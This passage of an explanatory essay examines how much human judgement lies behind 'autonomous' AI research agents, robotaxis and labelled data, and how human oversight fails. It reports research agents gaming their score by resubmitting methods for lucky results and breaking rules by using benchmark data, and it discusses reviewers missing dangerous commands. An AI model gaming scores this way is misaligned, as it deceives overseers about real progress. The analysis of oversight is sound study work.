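3. A model reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules, for example by using benchmark data or copying a more capable model's answers.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents.

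The cycle ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped improving.

The researchers had to decide in advance what would count as an improvement. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The researchers then took the geometric mean of these values over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left one version of the failure untouched. For example, a method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. They also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

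They made these judgements once, and the evaluator could then apply them to the agents' 1,601 methods across all the runs. The best method for each failure achieved between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal) of the possible improvement. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test or revise their ideas and because the agents' best method was the highest scorer out of about 150, which gave the agents more chances of a lucky result.

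In another experiment, the researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar. This is the strongest evidence in either study that agents can manage without human judgement when choosing methods, at least when a reliable score exists.

The agents in both groups started by reading the same human research, so their results do not show that human ideas are unnecessary. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach published in 2023. Removing the literature review lowered the sycophancy score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only one run with the review and one without.

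It is also unclear why different starting directions helped so much in April but not in August. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and their scores, so variety may have mattered less for these problems. The later agents also used a newer model and had the literature review to guide them.

Models also checked for cheating after each run, and found it in 39 of the 1,601 runs. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Opus 4.8, the same model the agents used, confirmed the cheating, so it could have missed tricks that people would recognise.

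| Decision | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and measure of success | Researchers | Researchers |
| Starting direction | Researchers, in vague terms | Agents, except in the runs that started from human ideas |
| Methods and experiments | Agents | Agents |
| Whether a method broke the rules | Researchers | Models, using rules written by researchers |
| When to stop | No rule described | A limit set by researchers: 48 hours or no further progress |

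An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost at most $960, plus computing. But this excludes the time people spent choosing and validating the benchmarks, the work that used most of the human judgement.

King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a model that only makes predictions lacks scientific autonomy, partly because people define its problem and its measure of success. Anthropic's agents did more, forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them, but people still supplied the problem and the measure of success.

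### Results that needed a human verdict

Much research has no fixed score, so someone who knows the subject has to judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on one of the questions.

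Those agents used Opus 4.8, as did the agents in Anthropic's August study. The same model could therefore do well when people had built a reliable measure and fail when it had to work out for itself what would make a good answer. Two cases are too few to establish this pattern, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But they were well qualified to judge the answers because they had already thought hard about the questions.

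In September 2026, there was a dispute over who deserved credit for discovering a new enzyme system. Anthropic said Claude had helped discover it. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, Claude received the results of four years of human judgement about what to study and which findings to trust. Those results would appear in a session log as information supplied by a user. Counting interventions or decisions during the session would therefore miss nearly all of that judgement, even if Claude then made an important contribution of its own.

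### Results that a program can check

For some kinds of research, a program can check correctness in place of a human reviewer. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid. Ding and colleagues cite systems that invent conjectures, try to prove them, and use a proof assistant to check each attempt. People then make no judgements about correctness, however many proofs the system produces. They still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended and whether it is worth proving.

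Programs can also check some results that are not proofs. AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepts only those that are algebraically correct. FunSearch uses a language model to write programs, then runs them to measure how well they perform. It has produced new mathematical results this way.

Anthropic has a similar test in which Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small model. The new version must still pass the original correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, but measuring it takes no human judgement.

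Tests are less reliable than proofs because they check only what their designers thought of, as the cheating in April shows. Physical measurements can also need interpretation. The team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny of how the compounds were identified raised doubts about what counted as a success.

The ChemCrow paper reports that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. The case for replacing human reviewers is therefore much stronger when the replacement is a proof assistant or a well-designed test than when it is another language model.

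### Choosing the next step

Researchers can't use any of these checks to decide what to try next, a choice people often describe as a matter of taste or judgement. Anthropic has evidence that models are getting better at making this choice. It compared, in four steps, the models' choices with those of its own researchers.

1. It took real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems.
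2. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour.
3. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next.
4. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had suggested the better step.

The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, but the increase is still good evidence of progress because both models faced the same 129 moments.

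The percentages do not show that models choose better than researchers. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, and says the comparison is not like-for-like. The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it were unknown. No person judged the steps, and a Claude judge might favour the way other Claude models reason.

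Anthropic checked for bias by running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases. This shows that the judge did not simply favour Claude, although it again had information about how well the researcher's choice had worked.

The overall result would depend on how often researchers take a wrong turn, which neither set of moments shows. If one moment in ten were like the detours and the rest like the strong steps, the judge would prefer the model about 24% of the time. The judge would prefer the model more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the moments were like the detours.

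## Whether the word "autonomous" hides human judgement

Critics from several fields argue that words such as "autonomous" and "driverless" hide the human judgement a system depends on. The criticism is strongest when people still make decisions while the system runs, because anyone unaware of this will misjudge what could make the system fail. It is weaker when the judgement came from people who labelled training data years earlier, because a system can depend on past teaching and still act alone. Experiments show that a system's name or description can change how much people trust it and whom they hold responsible, though not always in the way critics expect.

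The argument has three steps:

1. The system performs as it does because people exercise judgement.
2. Calling it autonomous implies that they don't.
3. People who hear the word therefore give credit, blame or trust to the wrong party.

Each step can fail separately. Some narrow tasks need no human help once a system is running. Readers may take "autonomous" to mean only that the system runs without human help, which implies nothing about how it was trained. Or they may misunderstand the word but never make a decision that depends on that misunderstanding.

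### Whose judgement goes unnoticed

Critics disagree about whose work the word hides. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft where people supervise automatic controls. She argued that designers who want to eliminate the operator automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. These include taking over when something goes wrong, which can take more skill than normal operation. She concluded that the more advanced a control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator". She was criticising designers' expectations and made no claim about how a word affects the public.

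The sociologist Harry Collins argues that users do the unnoticed work. In *Artificial Experts*, he says that a machine can mimic people if they help it out or overlook its mistakes. In a passage on the software-testing website DevelopSense, he compares computers to replacement hearts. An artificial heart does not do exactly the same job as a natural one, so the surrounding body compensates. People likewise "repair" the differences between a computer and whatever it replaced. For example, someone who reads "meet me at the bear at six" in a dictated message understands "bar" and may hardly notice correcting it. That correction takes interpretive judgement that no usage log would record.

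Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, focus on low-paid workers who label images and sort data. They argue that systems which seem autonomous are always "human-machine systems". They quote Bainbridge without her "may be", which turns her suggestion into a general law. They apply it to labelling, arguing that better image recognition leaves people with harder images to label. That is plausible, but Bainbridge's operators were in the control room while the plant ran, whereas most labellers finish their work before anyone uses the system.

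The computer scientist Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects to a different word, "collaboration". Ordinary software such as Photoshop involves its makers and its users, but most AI also involves people who label data. Saying that a user "collaborates" with the AI gives the machine credit for the labellers' work. Sarkar would prefer to call AI a tool. But by his own account, people credit a tool's output to its maker and its user, so calling AI a tool still doesn't tell readers that the labellers exist.

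Several critics use the term "heteromation", which Ekbia and Nardi introduced in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* for technology that pushes critical tasks onto its users. In *Automation and Heteromation*, Nardi and Ekbia (2017) define it as unpaid or barely paid work that supports technological systems and businesses, such as writing online reviews or scanning one's own groceries. This definition covers more than work people do so that a system appears automatic. Heteromation does not have to be hidden, since a shopper at a self-service till knows who is doing the work.

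Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, argue that platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk organise and obscure people's work in a way that creates an illusion of machine intelligence. A passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025) attributes the persistence of this work to global inequality, platforms that devalue certain kinds of labour, and "narratives of automation that mask dependence". Language is therefore only one of several causes on this view.

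Rani and Williams (2026), two International Labour Organization researchers writing in their own names, make the fullest version of the argument in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*. They call the story of independent AI a fundamental misunderstanding, and support this with examples from chatbots, driverless cars, content moderation and medical imaging. For cars, they cite both the labelling of training images and real-time remote assistance as proof that "full" autonomy still depends on human intervention. But labelling an image long before a drive is very different from helping a stopped car in real time.

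### Past, standing and live judgement

The argument is easier to test if it separates human judgement by when people exercise it. Past judgement is what people contributed during training, such as preference comparisons. Standing judgement is what people decided in advance and the system still applies, such as a rubric or a list of principles. Live judgement is what people decide during the task.

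One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the people involved all stop work today.

| Kind of judgement | Example | What happens if the people stop |
|---|---|---|
| Past | Labels used to train a model | The model works as before but learns nothing new from people |
| Standing | A rubric that a model uses to grade answers | Grading continues, but nobody can correct a bad criterion |
| Live | A user's correction or a remote assistant's answer | Some tasks stop, and others finish wrongly |

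Two of Sarkar's historical examples show why the difference matters. The automat was a twentieth-century restaurant where customers bought meals from a wall of coin-operated machines while cooks and dishwashers worked out of sight behind it. Anyone who thought the machines made the food was wrong about what was happening at the time, and a strike by the cooks would have left the machines empty. A phonograph record also separates listeners from musicians, but it plays without the musicians present. Sarkar objects to both because the workers lose credit. That complaint can be fair in both cases, but only the automat's customers were mistaken about how the machine worked.

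If past judgement counts, nearly every AI system depends on people. Sarkar discusses possible exceptions, such as programs that learn a game by playing against themselves and training images that developers generate with computer graphics. He replies that self-play needs a clear signal of success and synthetic data needs a good mathematical model of the subject, and he concludes that some tasks will always require human labels. That seems right for a quality such as helpfulness. In other areas, such as formal proof, programs can check success, though people still choose the problems.

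Extending the argument to those areas, on the grounds that people also invented the rules of chess, would make every machine dependent on human judgement. The claim would then no longer distinguish a system that works alone from one that needs human help every minute. Birhane and van Dijk's statement that such systems are "never fully autonomous" is therefore easiest to defend in this broad sense, but also least informative. If it means that people supply judgement while the system is running, it is much more informative but false for some systems.

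A single human decision can also belong to two categories. Rani and Williams note that algorithms struggle with satire and cultural nuance, so human moderators have to judge such content. A moderator who decides whether to remove a post exercises live judgement about that post. If the company then trains its next model on that decision, the decision also becomes past judgement. The conference paper *From Workers to Oracles* describes a similar arrangement called active learning, in which workers label the items a model is unsure about. It contrasts this with the way companies promote "AutoML" tools, promising workflows without people. If companies make that promise about a process in which workers still label uncertain items, the promise is false whatever "autonomous" implies.

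### The comparison with a trained professional

One reply to the critics is that people depend on past judgement too. A surgeon learned from teachers, textbooks and senior colleagues who corrected her, but her teachers are not performing the operation. If she decides what to do and does it without help, she acts autonomously. The same could be true of an AI system trained on human labels.

This is a good answer to the argument from past judgement. Sarkar might object that a surgeon forms her own judgements, whereas AI only replays human ones, a description he takes from the computer scientist Alan Blackwell. That description fits some systems better than others. Anthropic's research agents found methods that outperformed the ones its researchers had tuned, and this is hard to describe as a replay of anyone's labels. But when similar agents worked on sycophancy, nearly all their methods followed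 an approach that people had already published.

The reply works less well for standing judgement. Surgeons follow guidelines and hospital rules and still count as autonomous, partly because they decide how a rule applies to a particular patient. A model has some of this freedom too when it decides whether "harm" includes damage to someone's reputation. But the developer can rewrite the rule whenever it dislikes the results, as the constitutional AI researchers did with some of their principles. The more closely people watch the results and revise the rules, the more the system resembles a junior employee following detailed instructions.

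The reply does not cover judgement that humans supply while the system is working. If a surgeon stops halfway through an operation to ask a colleague where to cut, her training does not explain how she finished. An accurate account would mention the colleague, especially if the hospital is deciding whether she can operate alone.

The comparison also does not settle who is to blame. A surgeon can explain her decision, lose her licence or face a lawsuit. Birhane and van Dijk say that machines "can take no blame", and that treating them as responsible would take responsibility away from the people who actually have it. They accept that responsibility is often very hard to trace to individuals, but deny that this is a reason to assign it to a machine. Their point holds even for a system that runs with no human help, so a company can truthfully call its system autonomous and still be responsible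 for what the system does.

Credit raises a further problem, because a surgeon's teachers had salaries and professional standing. Rani and Williams cite surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which data workers at outsourcing firms earned $2.20 an hour in India and $1.10 in Kenya. These wages are objectionable whether or not the public knows about them, so the case for fair treatment does not depend on the claim that "autonomous" hides human judgement. Better descriptions of AI might increase pressure to raise pay, but a company could describe its labelling accurately and still pay badly.

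### What "driverless" leaves out

Driverless cars are a useful test because one operator, the robotaxi company Waymo, has published figures on live human help. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had been questioning companies about remote assistance, Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. The assistants give a car information or advice when it sends a request, but they do not steer or brake.

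The word "driverless" accurately describes how the car is controlled, since nobody sits at the wheel or operates it from a distance. But people may still help decide what the car should do. For example, a car might stop at a row of traffic cones and send a query to a human assistant about whether the lane is closed. The assistant interprets the scene through the cameras and confirms that it is, and the car then plans and drives its own way round.

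There are about 43 cars for each assistant. If all 70 assistants were always helping one car each, about 2.3% of the fleet would be receiving help at any moment. The percentage would be higher among cars on the road, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Both percentages are upper limits, because the number of assistants on duty does not show how often cars ask for help.

A small share of the time can include the decision that matters most. If people advise a car for ten seconds of a 20-minute trip, they are involved for 0.8% of it, but without the advice the car might have stayed at the cones.

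This dependence had practical effects in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to congestion. A city official who took "driverless" to mean that the cars needed no human help would not have anticipated this problem, and knowing how many people had labelled Waymo's training images would not have helped.

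### Whether wording changes what people believe

Most critics assert that language misleads people but do not measure whether it does. Sarkar says that terminology matters, and counts more than 2,250 papers containing the phrase "human-AI collaboration" by December 2022. The count shows that the phrase is popular, but not what readers infer from it. In *You cannot be serious!*, Collins and Evans (2008) discuss Hawk-Eye, which shows television viewers where a tennis or cricket ball went. They warn that viewers may overestimate how well technology can settle disputes, because the display does not draw attention to its margin of error. The concern is reasonable, but they present it as a danger, not a measured effect.

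Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of wording directly in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, which took up the case of a portrait made with AI that sold at auction for $432,000. They found that people who saw the AI as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility. They then described an AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The agent wording made people hold the artist less responsible and the technologist more responsible.

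This result supports the claim that descriptions affect who gets credit and blame. It does not fit the simpler claim that describing a machine as an agent transfers responsibility from people to the machine, since one group of people gained responsibility. The wording partly determined which people others noticed. The experiment concerned art, where the idea of a single creator may be unusually strong.

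Trust can depend on wording too. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 people, that described decision-making systems using different terms, such as "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex a system seemed and how people evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

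A survey of drivers comes closest to the question of live judgement. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, asked more than 2,000 people about driver-assistance systems from five carmakers, giving them only the systems' names. All five systems require the driver to keep supervising the car. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Many respondents had probably heard of Autopilot already, so its reputation may explain some of the difference. But if the name explains even part of it, a word can make people underestimate how much attention they have to pay.

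None of these studies tests the word "autonomous" on its own. They make it likely that the word affects some readers, but not that it makes them believe that no human judgement is involved.

The effect will also depend on the reader. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers have recently questioned the idea of a single public to whom such work is invisible. The engineers who order labels and the people who make them know the work exists. A regulator can demand figures, while a passenger sees only the name on the car. The scale behind Anthropic's research index, where "autonomous" is the top level, is unlikely to mislead anyone who reads all of it, but a headline that uses the word alone might.

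### When "human in the loop" claims too much

Companies and regulators often describe a system as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in its decisions or can stop them. This phrase can mislead in the opposite direction from "autonomous", by suggesting that the person exercises more judgement than they do.

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people struggle to monitor automated systems. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so operators have to rely on an alarm, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes required operators to keep a written log to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault so well that operators see nothing unusual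 until it is too late to recover.

She described a deeper difficulty with asking people to check a computer that makes better or faster decisions than they do. They cannot follow its reasoning in real time, so they can only decide whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which of its results to accept. She called such checking an impossible task. Debate and similar schemes try to make it possible by giving the person a smaller question to answer.

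One way around the difficulty is to make the computer decide more slowly, using methods that people can follow, though Bainbridge noted that this may be less efficient. Real human review therefore takes time, and a company that claims to have it without having slowed anything down should be able to explain how.

Her argument fits the evidence from coding agents, where most testers approved a clearly dangerous command among routine ones. Rani and Williams describe over-reliance among doctors, which they call automation bias. They also say that human oversight of medical AI is essential, but automation bias weakens it as a remedy, because a doctor who accepts whatever the program suggests adds very little oversight.

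The Waymo figures can also illustrate this error. Suppose a company with 43 cars per assistant advertised that people supervise every car. An assistant who divided an hour equally among the cars would have about 84 seconds for each and would miss almost everything that happened. Waymo's assistants instead respond to requests, which is a better use of their time, but the car must detect when it needs help. A car that misclassifies a situation with complete confidence won't send a request, so no assistant will learn of the error in time.

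Overstating human judgement can also misplace blame. If a record shows that a named person approved an action, investigators may hold that person responsible for an error they had no realistic chance of catching. Birhane and van Dijk worry that companies will escape responsibility by blaming a machine, but a company could also escape it by blaming a reviewer who had only 84 seconds to check the action.

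Live judgement may also get worse while the number of people supplying it stays the same. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen in software if programmers who review an agent's code stop writing their own. A company could then truthfully report the same number of reviewers every year while those reviewers became worse at finding mistakes.

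### What a description would have to disclose

An accurate description has to cover past, standing and live judgement separately, because knowing about one tells us little about the others. Rani and Williams propose that AI companies disclose where their training data came from and submit to independent audits of working conditions. For medical systems and driverless cars, they want certificates showing that data workers had appropriate training and fair pay. These measures would reveal a lot about past judgement, but not how often a deployed car needs human help.

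Pay and headcount would also not fully show who does the judging. According to the conference paper *Human Labor Behind AI*, AI laboratories increasingly rely on specialists for evaluation, safety and alignment, as well as on low-paid workers for simple tasks. A disclosure that covered only labelling would omit, for example, a physician who wrote a rubric.

At a minimum, a developer would need to report the following:

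- who supplied the training labels, what instructions they had and how much time they spent;
- who wrote the rules the system applies, who can change them, and how anyone checks that the system applies them as intended;
- how often people step in during a task, what they decide, and what happens if nobody is available;
- how much time and information reviewers have, and how many serious errors they catch when someone plants them deliberately;
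- how many failed attempts people discarded, and who answers for the system's mistakes.

The planted errors are necessary because the number of interventions does not show whether overseers reviewed the work carefully or approved it routinely. The discarded attempts matter most for research systems, whose developers often do not say how they chose the results they publish.

Suppose the developer of a coding agent reports that 40 engineers wrote its rules, that users intervened in 12% of tasks, usually to change the plan, and that reviewers caught 7 of 20 planted faults. Readers could then see that the agent completes most tasks without help and that its reviewers miss about two-thirds of serious faults. The developer could truthfully have called the same agent "autonomous" or said that it had a "human in the loop".

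Companies could publish a rate of interventions per 1,000 tasks without revealing much about how their systems work, and those that already keep logs could update it every few months. This would address two possible objections, that figures like these reveal trade secrets and that they quickly go out of date, although exact staffing plans could still be sensitive. Companies could also keep using short names. For example, a robotaxi operator could still call its cars driverless and publish how often they request human guidance.
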